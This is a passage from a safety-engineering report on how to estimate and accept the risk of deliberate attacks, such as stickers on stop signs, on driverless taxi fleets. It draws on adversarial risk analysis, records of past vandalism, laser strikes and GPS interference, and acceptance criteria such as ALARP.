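The laser attack goes from ranking below the fake sign to ranking well above it, and its target rises by two levels, although nobody has learned anything new about either attack. The draft failed its vote. Braband, citing his 2015 paper with Schäbe, concludes that calculating security risks is very complex and that engineers should avoid it. He would rather the railway operator and the safety authority decide which class of attacker the system must withstand.

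The objection to arithmetic on ordinal scores is sound, but it does not apply to probabilities. A probability of 0.2 is twice a probability of 0.1, so an analyst who can supply a probability can multiply it.

### Attackers who respond to the analysis

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even well-trained and unbiased experts can fail when estimating the chance of an attack, because attackers may use the experts' analysis or know things that the experts do not.

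In one example, experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably would not work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the attacks ranked most likely never happen. Another attacker, who has no idea what will work, tries whatever the experts rate as most likely to succeed. The ranking then comes true, but a random ranking would too, because this attacker follows whatever ranking the experts give.

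Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem if the attacker can do research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, and attack B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack and save 900,000 people if that attack comes, or protect lightly against both and save 800,000 in either case. An attacker who knows only the two percentages chooses B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 60% chance that the attacker learns it will and uses it, and a 40% chance that the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time.

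| Defence | Expected lives saved if the attacker cannot test B | Expected lives saved if the attacker can test B |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Light protection against both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

Which defence is better depends on what the attacker can find out, and the defender may not know that. An attacker who had privately run the same trials as Wang and colleagues would use only the two successful combinations on the road, and none of the other 28. The chance of success therefore also depends on the attacker, and the average success rate over everything the developer tested understates it.

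Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, type B attacks are easier than type A attacks for both elite and ordinary attackers, but look harder in the combined figures. Elite attackers succeeded with 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and ordinary attackers with 5% and 10%. Because the elite nearly always chose A, the combined success rates were 46% for A and 11% for B. A defender relying on the combined rates would naturally strengthen the protection against A. If that pushes attackers towards B, a larger share of attacks will succeed.

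Brown and Cox criticised Ezell's formula for terrorism risk, and Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. Ezell also objected to their toy examples. Brown and Cox are right that a toy example can refute a general claim, but it does not show how often the problem occurs in practice. A teenager with a sticker is unlikely to have read the developer's risk ranking, but an organised group that wants to stop the fleet might well look for it. Developers who publish their safety cases should assume that such a group will look for the ranking.

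### Probability as a degree of belief

Much of the case against using a probability depends on defining it as a frequency, the share of many similar trials in which something happens. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what they know, so it doesn't require a series of similar trials. A developer who believes an attack next year is 2% likely should find a bet on the attack as attractive as a bet, with the same stakes, on drawing the one red ball from a bag of 50.

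Aven (2010) accommodates both views by defining risk through events, their consequences and the uncertainty about them. Under this definition, probabilities describe the risk, either as frequencies or as degrees of belief, but are not the risk itself. This greatly weakens Braband's point that attacks are not random, since people can be uncertain about things that are not random, such as whether a neighbour has already bought a laser. Singpurwalla, a statistician, argues on practical grounds that uncertainty has to be quantified, because choosing rationally between actions means weighing their possible outcomes.

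Assigning this probability remains difficult. Guikema and Aven (2010), in *Assessing risk from intelligent attacks*, point out that the defender may know very little about the attackers' motives and plans, and that the probability of an attack depends on the measures the defender takes. The developer therefore needs a separate degree of belief for each defence under consideration.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

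Adversarial risk analysis is a method for producing those numbers. Banks, Ríos and Ríos Insua set it out in a book in 2015, and Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, work through a case. The defender does not guess the probability of an attack directly, but models the attacker's decision:

1. The defender lists the possible defences and the attacks open to the attacker, including no attack.
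2. For each defence d, the defender writes down what the attacker would expect to gain from each attack, after subtracting costs and the penalty for being caught.
3. The defender does not know how the attacker values these things, so each unknown quantity gets a range of values with probabilities attached.
4. A computer draws one value for each quantity, which creates one imaginary attacker, and finds that attacker's best choice.
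5. It repeats the draw many times. The share of imaginary attackers who choose attack a is the probability of that attack under defence d.

In symbols, with A*(d) for the best choice of a randomly drawn attacker:

P(a given d) = P(A*(d) = a)

The defender then calculates the expected result of each defence with these probabilities and picks the best one.

The case concerns a Spanish company with 60 employees and an online document service. A competitor may flood the service with traffic up to 30 times in a year to take the company's customers. Rios Insua and colleagues estimate that the market share at stake is worth €1.5 million, that each attack costs €792 and has a 0.2% chance of being detected, and that a detected competitor loses €2.43 million on average. Without special protection, each of 1,000 imaginary competitors attacks, usually close to 30 times, but none attacks if the company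 buys the strongest protection, for €12,000.

The method answers Guikema and Aven's point, because the probability changes with the defence. It also partly answers Brown and Cox, who object to analysts assigning a probability from their own information without modelling an attacker's decision and future information.

Draeger and Hahndel (2017), in *Simulation-based Unified Risk Assessment for Safety and Security*, describe the limiting case, in which the attacker knows everything in the model and wants to do as much damage as possible. They represent possible futures as a tree. Where chance decides between branches, the risk is the probability-weighted average of the branches. Where the attacker decides, the worst branch gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. For example, if a sticker had a 1%, 2% or 10% chance of causing a crash, depending on which of three junctions it was placed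 at, an attacker who picked a junction at random would have a 4.3% chance of causing a crash, and one who knew the figures would have a 10% chance. The calculation assumes that an attacker is already at work, so it does not give the probability of an attack.

Adversarial risk analysis has a similar starting point. In the Spanish case, Rios Insua and colleagues simulated 1,000 decisions by a competitor whose existence, motive and choice of weapon they took as given. They had better evidence for the company's risk of fire, which they estimated at about 2% a year from 147 fires in five years of fire-brigade records. They had no such records for the competitor and relied on expert judgement for much of the rest. They recommend testing how much the result changes when the inputs change.

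Suppose, in a simplified example for the taxis, that a sticker costs $50 and the penalty for being caught is $50,000. The attacker values success at between $0 and $10,000, with every value in that range equally likely, and attacks if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. The developer is considering a defence that would cut an attack's chance of success from 50% to 10%.

| Assumed chance of being caught | Share who attack without the defence | Share who attack with the defence |
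|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 49% | 9% |
| 0 to 1% | 94% | 70% |

The defence deters most of the attackers under the first assumption and about a quarter of them under the second. The developer has little evidence for choosing between the two assumptions. The percentages apply only to people who are already considering the attack, and the model does not estimate how many such people there are.

### Leaving the probability out

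Norway has debated whether its national standards for risk should include the likelihood of an attack. Busmundrud, Maal and colleagues compared two of these standards in *Tilnærminger til risikovurderinger for tilsiktede uønskede handlinger*, written for the agency that manages Norwegian defence property. NS 5814, from 2008, defines risk as a combination of likelihood and consequences. NS 5832, from 2014, covers deliberate acts and intentionally leaves out the likelihood of a scenario. It defines risk as the relationship between the threat to an asset and the asset's vulnerability to that threat.

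Its defenders say that likelihood is often difficult or impossible to estimate. The critics reply that without it, a far-fetched attack with terrible consequences ranks above a common one with moderate consequences. The critics have a point, because somebody has to decide which threats to list, and an analyst who includes stickers but leaves out a satellite-mounted laser has judged likelihood without recording it.

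Leaving out the likelihood of an attack can still be reasonable if the developer is open about it. Askeland, Flage and Guikema (2021), in *Assessing the risk reducing effect of measures against intelligent attacks*, include among the common methods a screening approach that ignores the probability of attack. It leads to a conditional claim about what happens if somebody attempts a given attack. For the taxis, such a claim might be that a sticker of a stated size hides a stop sign on fewer than one approach in a thousand. An assessor can test that on a track before release. The claim does not show that the total risk is acceptable, because it leaves out the chance of an attempt.

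### What a safety authority could accept

Safety authorities already accept a good deal of expert judgement. For example, rating how controllable a hazard is under ISO 26262 requires someone to judge what drivers will do. An assessor who doubts that rating can ask for a trial with real drivers, but a developer who states a 2% chance of a sticker attack next year can offer no comparable trial. Whether or not an attack happened that year, the outcome would not prove the figure wrong.

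Forecasters can earn trust by being calibrated, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happen. Demonstrating this takes a long record of similar forecasts, and nobody has one for attacks on driverless taxis. Experience in related fields is discouraging. Brown and Cox cite research in which expert forecasts of what political leaders and combatants would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that published estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by up to a factor of a billion. Estimates for sticker attacks, which are much more ordinary events, would probably vary less, but two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of a hundred while both reasoning properly from what they know.

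Braband adds that a business can act on its own best guess because it is looking for the best solution under uncertainty. He finds subjective probabilities hard to deal with in safety, where people's lives are at stake and an authority has to accept the assessment. The Spanish company was mostly deciding how to protect its own money, whereas a taxi operator would be applying its beliefs about attackers to pedestrians who never agreed to them.

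A degree of belief about attack attempts is therefore not enough to support a claim that the total risk is acceptable. It still helps the developer decide which defence to build first, provided that the choice stays the same under reasonable changes in the guesses.

The developer can give the authority a firmer figure by calculating how many attacks the safety case allows. Suppose it allows one crash from sticker attacks every ten years. With the figures for the printed pattern, a sticker that stays up for a week will almost certainly cause a crash, so the limit is about one attack in ten years. If the operator notices the missed signs and reroutes the taxis within an hour, only about four taxis pass the sticker, and the chance of a crash falls to 2%. The limit then rises to five attacks a year. An assessor can check that arithmetic and test the one-hour response before release. Judging whether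 there will be more than five attacks a year is easier than estimating an exact probability, and a record of how often people already tamper with signs would help.

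## Counting past interference with road traffic and aviation

The fleet in the last example could absorb about five sticker attacks a year if the operator rerouted the taxis within an hour. To judge whether attacks would stay below five, a developer can look at how often people already interfere with traffic in other ways. They throw rocks from bridges, take road signs, set fire to robotaxis, point lasers at pilots and broadcast false satellite signals. Only taking signs is even a borderline attack on a car's perception. But nearly all of these acts depend on people deciding to interfere, and police forces and aviation bodies have counted some of them for years.

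Turning a count into a rate means dividing it by exposure, such as miles driven or flights flown. The analyst also has to allow for incidents that nobody recorded:

True rate = recorded incidents ÷ (share of incidents recorded × exposure)

For example, if the police learn of half of all rock-throwing incidents, the true rate is twice the recorded one. Multiplying the true rate by the share of incidents that hurt someone gives a rate of harm.

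### Thrown objects and missing signs

Thrown objects cause few deaths compared with ordinary driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Idle Hands Create Unthinkable Road Hazards* cites an NHTSA average of 18 deaths a year from thrown objects on American roads between 1987 and 1997. Assuming Americans drove roughly 2 trillion miles a year in that period, the rate was 0.0009 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a thousandth of the human benchmark. At that rate, the fleet of 5,000 taxis would have one such death in about 440 years.

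Even that rate overstates deaths from deliberate acts, because some of the 18 deaths were caused by objects that fell by accident. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimates that road debris of all kinds, much of it vehicle parts and lost cargo, killed 433 people in the United States between 2018 and 2023, or about 72 a year.

Incidents are far more common than deaths, but the counts depend heavily on who is counting. State police in Pennsylvania recorded 282 in 2011, 229 in 2012 and 213 in 2013, according to Insurance Journal (2014), in a category that covers any missile thrown into an occupied vehicle or onto a road. In Britain a minister told Parliament in 1996 that nobody collected figures centrally for objects thrown from motorway bridges, as Hansard, the official record of debates, shows. Three years later the police accident form still had no specific entry for them, although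 the government thought that up to three incidents a year caused serious injury on the main roads it ran (Hansard again). Later figures come from requests to individual police forces, which HuffPost UK and Heart's *Thames Valley* (2013) reported:

| Year | Police forces that gave figures | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9 | 457 |
| 2011 | 10 | 395 |
| 2012 | 14 | Almost 1,000 |

The four extra forces probably account for much of the jump in 2012, but not all of it, since Nottinghamshire alone went from 64 incidents to 190. That year Leicestershire recorded 212 and Cambridgeshire 8. Population can't explain a gap that wide, so either the habit is very local or the two forces record it differently.

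Surges can also be local. The Washington State Patrol's *WSP Chief Batiste Asks for Public's Help in Rock Throwing Incidents* (2021) counted 75 incidents in the first half of that year, with six people injured in the last two and a half weeks. A national yearly average would hide a surge like this, which matters for a taxi fleet because it operates in particular cities.

A fatal case in Florida shows how hard it can be to establish intent when a sign is missing. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, a truck hit a car at a junction in Hillsborough County and killed the three 18-year-olds inside. The stop sign that should have halted the car was lying beside the road. Police charged three people aged 19 and 20, who admitted stealing about 20 signs in the area but denied touching this one. A jury convicted them of manslaughter and theft in 1997. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that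 this was believed to be the first American case in which vandalism of a sign had led to a multiple manslaughter conviction. The judge sentenced each of them to 15 years, and they stayed free on bond while they appealed.

The evidence was weaker than the verdict suggested. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a driver testified that he had seen a truck backing towards the sign the day before the crash and had found the sign on the ground after lunch. Other witnesses later said it had been down for days. In February 2001 the appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions because of the prosecutor's remarks in closing argument. Davis (2001), in *Cole v. State*, called it an "extremely close case". The state dropped the manslaughter charges that May. A count of deaths from deliberate sign removal would have included three added in 1997 that had to be marked as doubtful in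 2001.

If the sign did lie there for days, the one-hour response could not rely on the road authority to notice a missing or altered sign first. The operator would have to detect it from the taxis' own data.

### Robotaxis as targets

Driverless taxis have also been attacked, mostly by crude means. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco broke the window of a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and threw a firework inside. The car burned, but Fortune (2024) reported that it was empty and nobody was hurt. That July, prosecutors charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism for allegedly slashing the tyres of Waymo cars in the city over three days (OECD, *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism*, 2024). In January 2025 people in Los Angeles smashed an empty Waymo's windows and tore off its doors (Ticong, *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*).

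The largest incident occurred in June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. A Waymo representative told Fortune (2025) that the violence had damaged at least six of the company's cars, and heise online's *Vandalism* reported at least five burned. Waymo suspended its service in the city centre. Two months later, the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced four more counts of vandalism against one man.

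Waymo had more than 1,500 vehicles at the time of the protests, according to CBT News, so the six damaged cars were about 0.4% of the fleet. At the same rate, a fleet of 5,000 taxis would have 20 damaged cars. But all six were damaged in one episode, when protesters approached a row of parked taxis, smashed windows, slashed tyres and sprayed slogans against the immigration authorities (Time, 2025). A developer who counts them as six independent attacks will be far too confident about next year's number, which depends mostly on whether another protest passes a row of parked taxis.

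The motive is also uncertain. The slogans concerned immigration policy, and Ticong quotes Waymo as saying it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had specifically targeted its vehicles. An insurer would count this as an attack on robotaxis, but someone estimating how many people want to defeat a robotaxi's perception might not.

People have also interfered without damaging anything. Fortune (2026) reported that a prankster in San Francisco arranged for 50 Waymos to be ordered to the same street. The prank didn't use stickers or lasers, though a phantom obstacle might also block a street with taxis.

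These incidents include no confirmed perception attack on a vehicle in public use. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because such an attack could easily go unnoticed. A burnt-out car is obvious, but if a taxi misses a sign altered with stickers and meets no crossing traffic, the log entry looks like an ordinary mistake.

The tyre-slashing case is the most useful for judging the limit of five sticker attacks a year. If the charges are right, one man carried out 17 acts of vandalism in three days. Someone equally determined, with a stack of working stickers, could reach the fleet's yearly limit in an afternoon. Whether the fleet stays within the limit therefore depends less on how many people in a city dislike robotaxis than on whether even one of them has working stickers and keeps using them.

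### Lasers aimed at pilots

A laser pointed at a cockpit can dazzle a pilot for a few seconds or longer. American pilots report these strikes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the reports form an unusually long record of deliberate interference. *Laser/aircraft illumination statistics*, a page on a laser safety website, compiles the older figures. Later figures come from *Aviation Safety* (2022) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress; AVweb's news report *FAA*; and two FAA releases, *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Continue to be Dangerously High* (2025) and *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). Engadget's *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year* (2026) gives the latest count.

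| Year | Reported laser strikes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,213 | *Laser/aircraft illumination statistics* |
| 2020 | 6,852 | *Laser/aircraft illumination statistics* |
| 2021 | 9,723 | GAO |
| 2022 | 9,457 | AVweb |
| 2023 | 13,304 | AVweb |
| 2024 | 12,840 | FAA |
| 2025 | 10,994 | FAA |
| January–July 2026 | 4,470 | Engadget |

Reports of laser strikes more than doubled between 2019 and 2023 and have fallen since. Some of that change reflects how readily pilots report strikes. Reports also rose from about 4,000 in 2014 to over 7,000 in 2015, and an FAA official said a study attributed about half of that increase to more lasers and half to pilots being more willing to report them. But there have been anecdotes since about 2017 of some pilots reporting only the worse incidents. Nobody knows what share of strikes pilots report, so the "share recorded" in the formula is a guess, and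 the true share may change from year to year.

Dividing reported laser strikes by flights does not give a reliable measure of risk. In 2020, US passenger and cargo flights fell by 38% while reported strikes rose by 10%, so the rate increased from 599 to 1,063 per million flights. The strike count also includes police and rescue helicopters, which are often targeted, but the flight count apparently leaves them out.

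Laser strikes on aircraft rarely cause harm. Of 57,422 incidents reported between 2011 and 2021, 302 involved an eye effect or a claimed injury, about one in 190. As of January 2024, no laser strike had led to an aircraft accident. Strikes can still affect a flight without causing an accident. Some pilots have turned back or broken off a rescue, and an Australian study found that 15 of 1,316 strikes had incapacitated a member of the flight crew.

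Even the FAA's count of injuries since 2010 has changed, falling from 328 in March 2025 to 322 in 2026, a figure also reported in RTTNews' *Pilots Reported 4,470 Laser Strikes On Aircraft* (2026). A running total can fall only if someone removes cases. The laser safety website had reported that the FAA sometimes marks an incident as an injury when the description clearly rules one out, and removing such entries would explain the drop.

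GAO found similar gaps later in the reporting process. Pilots returned the FAA's questionnaire for about 12% of the 8,221 incidents in a year from 2020 to 2021. Between July 2016 and September 2020, the FAA reported four prosecutions to Congress, while GAO found 44. The FAA missed most of these cases despite a legal duty to report them, so a developer should be careful with counts that depend on volunteers.

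The record also helps estimate the attacker's chance of being caught, which the last section had to assume. Between 2005 and 2013, police made 134 arrests for 17,725 reported laser strikes, or 0.75%. For missiles thrown at cars in the Thames Valley in 2012, Heart reported five arrests and almost 120 cases, or about 4%. Both rates fall within the 0 to 10% range in the deterrence example, and the laser rate also falls within the lower range of 0 to 1%, in which most attackers went ahead despite the defence. Someone who walks up to a robotaxi is easier to identify, since the cars' cameras recorded the tyre-slashing. Those cameras would be less useful against someone who attached a sticker at night and left before a taxi came.

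British Transport Police recorded 466 laser incidents against trains between April 2011 and October 2016, or about 85 a year. The British government believed the true number was higher, because the police did not have to record the offence as a crime.

### Satellite navigation after 2022

Airliners use satellite signals to find their position, which are weak by the time they reach the aircraft. A jammer drowns them out with a stronger signal. A spoofer broadcasts counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit.

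The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects data that aircraft record automatically. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the rate at which they lost the American GPS signal:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
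| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

At the start of 2023, a straight-line projection of the rise from 2021 to 2022 would have given 36.5 losses per 1,000 flights for 2024. The actual rate was about 50% higher. Reports of spoofing grew even faster, by 193% between 2023 and 2025, while reports of jamming grew by 67% (IATA, 2026).

Aviation's own history would have given the analyst little warning. IATA names military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference that disrupts civil flights, and the European regulator EASA lists the areas around conflict zones, the Baltic and the eastern Mediterranean among the worst affected. Many of the affected airliners are presumably bystanders to someone else's conflict. Solar storms, reflections from buildings and a faulty television transmitter can also disrupt the signal without any attacker.

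The two ways of counting are far apart. Faqir (2025), in *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report*, compared them for January 2023 to September 2024:

| Method | Events | Events per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Interference that airlines reported | 36,253 | 0.77 |
| Signal losses that aircraft recorded | 998,073 | 79.85 |

The recorded rate is about 100 times the reported one. The two sets cover different flights, and the recorded losses can have any cause, so the ratio doesn't show that crews report only 1% of attacks. The recorded rate also conflicts with IATA's risk assessment, which draws on the same data programme and gives 39.9 and 56.1 for the two years that Faqir's period falls in. The two analyses presumably define a loss differently.

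Automatic recording can also miss interference. A spoofed receiver still produces a position, so a count of lost signals can miss it, and IATA was still developing a measure for spoofing in early 2026. Perception attacks can go unrecorded for the same reason. A taxi can log a lidar failure, but if a sticker has hidden a sign, the taxi may log every component as working normally.

India's regulator required airlines to report all GPS interference from November 2023, and GPS World reported that the government counted 1,951 cases over the next two years. That figure doesn't show whether interference over India had risen, because there is no baseline from before reporting became mandatory.

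IATA's summary of 2025 lists 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights and attributes none of them to this interference. Pilots have other instruments and can ask air traffic control for directions. Interference has still forced some flights to reroute or divert. Aircraft also recorded 15,023 ground-proximity warnings at cruising height in the period Faqir studied, and the rate of these warnings rose by 298%. A driverless taxi has no pilot to recognize a false warning, so aviation's low rate of harm per incident may not apply to it.

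### No attacks in n miles

The count of confirmed sticker crashes on the fleet would, with luck, be zero. Zero is still evidence about the rate, and there is a standard way to calculate how much. Suppose the taxis drive n miles and nobody carries out a fatal attack. If such attacks occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of n quiet miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

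e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the earlier figure of 250 million miles without a death comes from it. For fatal attacks over the same distance, the bound is again 1.2 per 100 million miles, which equals the human benchmark. If each attack kills one person, a year without a fatal attack is therefore compatible with a true death rate per mile from attacks alone that is as high as the rate from all human drivers' accidents.

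No safety case would allow attacks that much. The distance needed grows as the allowance shrinks:

| Share of the benchmark allowed for attacks | Bound per 100 million miles | Miles without a fatal attack | Years for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 250 million | 1 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 2.5 billion | 10 |
| 1% | 0.012 | 25 billion | 100 |

These distances assume that investigators would recognise every fatal attack as an attack. If they recognise only a share d, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). With d at one in ten, a year with no recognised fatal attacks on the fleet gives a bound of 12 per 100 million miles, ten times the benchmark. The Tampa case suggests that attacks can be hard to recognise even when police investigate three deaths and a jury hears the evidence.

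For lasers, exposure can be measured in strikes instead of miles. Pilots in eight countries have reported more than 137,000 strikes since 2004, and none had caused an accident by January 2024. If we round the total down to 100,000 to leave out the most recent strikes, the upper bound is 3 accidents per 100,000 strikes. At the 2025 United States rate of 10,994 strikes a year, that bound allows about one accident every three years. The record is therefore strong evidence that a single strike seldom causes an accident, but it is much weaker evidence that there will be no accidents in the next decade.

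The assumption of a constant rate is the hardest to defend. It is a fair approximation for accidents as long as the software and the roads stay the same, but a single published sticker pattern could change the rate of attacks within days. Miles driven without an attack before the publication are almost no evidence of the rate after it.

They do reveal something about how often such publications occur, but for that purpose the evidence has to be counted in years. Let q be the chance that a working recipe appears and someone uses it in any given year, and assume that q stays the same. The probability of y quiet years is (1 − q)^y, and setting it to 5% gives:

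| Quiet years | 95% upper bound on q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

After ten years without such an event, the developer still cannot rule out a one-in-four chance of one in the next year. A fleet ten times larger would drive ten times as many miles in those years, but the bound would not improve. By this measure, a developer who quotes billions of miles without an attack may have the equivalent of five or six observations.

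### Lack of motive or lack of targets

Researchers put stickers on a stop sign in 2018. If nobody has used the idea on a public road since then, the usual explanation is that there was hardly anything to attack, although a developer might argue that nobody wants to. Waymo had 1,500 vehicles in four areas of the United States in mid-2025, and it had reached 11 major cities only by August 2026, according to Fortune. Ordinary cars that read signs are common, but their drivers can ignore the display, so a sticker would seldom achieve much.

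If attacks have been rare because people lack a motive, they will stay rare as the fleet grows, but if the reason was a lack of targets, they should grow at least in proportion to the fleet. There is too little robotaxi data to choose between these forecasts, but the other records provide evidence about both.

Past incidents weaken the argument that attackers lack a motive. The burned cars and slashed tyres show that some people are willing to damage robotaxis, whatever their reasons. Satellite interference can also harm people nobody meant to target, as when airliners lose their position because of wars that have nothing to do with them. The robotaxi incidents suggest that people who wanted to stop a taxi used whatever was at hand, so perception attacks may stay rare as long as they take more effort than using a firework.

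The record of laser strikes on aircraft weakens the simple version of the second forecast. In 2020 the number of flights fell by more than a third but strikes still rose, so the number of targets did not limit them. *Laser/aircraft illumination statistics* reproduces, from Aviation Week, the FAA's list of possible reasons for the strikes, which includes the low price of lasers, their abundance in shops and online, and the number given as gifts. If perception attacks followed the same course, they would depend on how many people had a working device or pattern, and a rate per mile would predict them poorly.

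Restricting lasers may not quickly reverse the rise in strikes on aircraft. Australian states imposed severe limits on laser power and possession in mid-2008, but the rate of strikes kept rising for four more years. A sticker pattern would be harder to restrict than a laser because anyone can copy and print it.

A quiet record therefore does not justify a fixed low attack rate in the safety case, but the developer can state the rate as an assumption with a limit. The fleet can tolerate five attacks a year, or an average of 0.42 a month. If attacks occurred independently at that rate, three or more would fall in the same month less than 1% of the time, or about once in nine years. The safety case could state that if three attacks are recognised in a month, the assumption lapses and the operator restricts the service. Before release, an assessor can check whether the operator has a way to recognise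 an altered sign, how long recognition takes in a trial with planted stickers, and who has the authority to restrict the service.

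## Applying acceptance criteria for accidental risk to deliberate attacks

A limit of five sticker attacks a year depends on how many crashes are considered acceptable. The earlier example allowed one every ten years. In a real safety case, that figure comes from an acceptance criterion, and engineers and regulators wrote the usual criteria for accidental risk.

| Criterion | Rule | Input it needs |
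|---|---|---|
| Limits on individual risk | Nobody's yearly risk of death may exceed a fixed figure | Risk to the people most exposed |
| ALARP | The developer reduces risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth | Cost of each defence and the deaths it would prevent |
| GAMAB | A new system is at least as safe overall as the one it replaces | Risk of the old system |
| Positive risk balance | Automated driving causes less harm overall than human driving | Harm caused by comparable human drivers |
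| US unreasonable risk | The manufacturer recalls vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk | Seriousness of the hazard and whether it will cause harm |

### Limits on individual risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the people responsible have made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE did not write these limits for traffic. American roads, with about 40,000 deaths a year among some 340 million people, are already slightly above the limit for the public.

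Minimum endogenous mortality, a criterion from the railways, works in a similar way. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children aged about 5 to 15, which is roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. The European rail standard EN 50126 allows a new system to add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

If a sticker stays on a stop sign for a week, the figures for the printed pattern imply that the taxis miss the sign 700 times and crash 3.5 times on average. If one such crash in 100 kills somebody (an invented figure), the attack causes 0.035 deaths on average. Spread over a city of a million people, the risk is 1 in 29 million per person, far inside the broadly acceptable band. But if the danger falls equally on 350 people who use the junction regularly, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the attack. That equals HSE's limit for a whole year and is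 ten times the railway limit.

An accident analyst can calculate the risk at the most dangerous junction, but an attacker can make any junction the most dangerous one. The risk to the people who use a junction therefore depends on how many attacks occur and where. The developer can avoid guessing either by applying the limit to a single attack. If the operator reroutes the taxis within an hour, the expected deaths fall to 0.0002, and each of the 350 people has about a 1 in 1.75 million risk of death. An assessor can check that claim before release, although a second attack on the same junction in the same year would push the risk above 1 in a million.

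### ALARP and the price of a defence

ALARP goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 judgment that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. A mine owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. The test therefore favours safety, because a measure is still compulsory when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

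HSE has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, but its inspectors have rules of thumb. Its nuclear division started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With D for the deaths a defence prevents each year, V for the value of preventing one death, F for the disproportion factor and C for the yearly cost, the developer must install the defence if:

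D × V × F ≥ C

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets V at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This figure values small reductions in risk across many people, not any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death.

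Take a defence that costs $20 million a year for the whole fleet, and a factor of 3:

D ≥ 20 ÷ (14.2 × 3) = 0.47 deaths a year

The developer knows the cost, and the government and the regulator supply the other two numbers. D still depends on the attacker. If the defence stops every week-long sticker attack, D is 0.035 times the number of attacks a year.

| Guessed attacks a year | Deaths prevented | Value after the factor of 3 | Must the developer install it? |
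|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | $1.5 million | No |
| 10 | 0.35 | $14.9 million | No |
| 14 | 0.49 | $20.9 million | Yes |
| 100 | 3.5 | $149 million | Yes |

Whether the defence is required depends much more on the expected number of attacks than on the disproportion factor. An assessor who expects one attack a year would reject the defence, and one who expects a hundred would require it, both by a wide margin. Raising the disproportion factor from 2 to 10 lowers the point at which the defence becomes compulsory from about 20 attacks a year to about 4.

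Even a correct count of past attacks would not determine D, because attackers can switch methods. Suppose 14 sticker attacks a year would occur without the defence. If half the attackers respond by unscrewing the stop sign instead, with the same result, the defence prevents 0.245 deaths, its value falls to $10.4 million, and the developer may refuse it.

HSE expects developers to vary the uncertain inputs, especially when they use the calculation to argue that a further measure is not worthwhile. It names event frequency as one input that is often poorly known. The calculation above is not robust by that standard, because its answer changes within the range of reasonable guesses.

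Sometimes a cheaper measure lets assessors reach the same decision without agreeing on the attack rate. Once the operator can reroute the taxis within an hour, a sticker attack causes 0.0002 deaths on average, and the $20 million defence would be compulsory only at more than 2,300 attacks a year, so both assessors could reject it. But rerouting doesn't help the first pedestrian whom a laser hides from a taxi's lidar, so this approach does not work for every attack.

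A defence may also prevent accidents. If a second sensor cost $20 million a year and prevented one accidental death every two years, it would be compulsory even if nobody attacked a taxi. A developer should therefore count the accident benefits first and add a guess about attackers only if those benefits don't justify the cost.

### Good practice instead of a frequency

A defender of ALARP could reply that inspectors seldom rely on this calculation. HSE starts from established good practice and considers decisions straightforward where that practice fits the circumstances. A cost-benefit calculation can't be the only argument, nor can it be used to undermine good practice. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies HSE's three bands to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". On this view, the developer can show that a risk is ALARP by installing what competent developers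 install, without stating how often anyone will attack.

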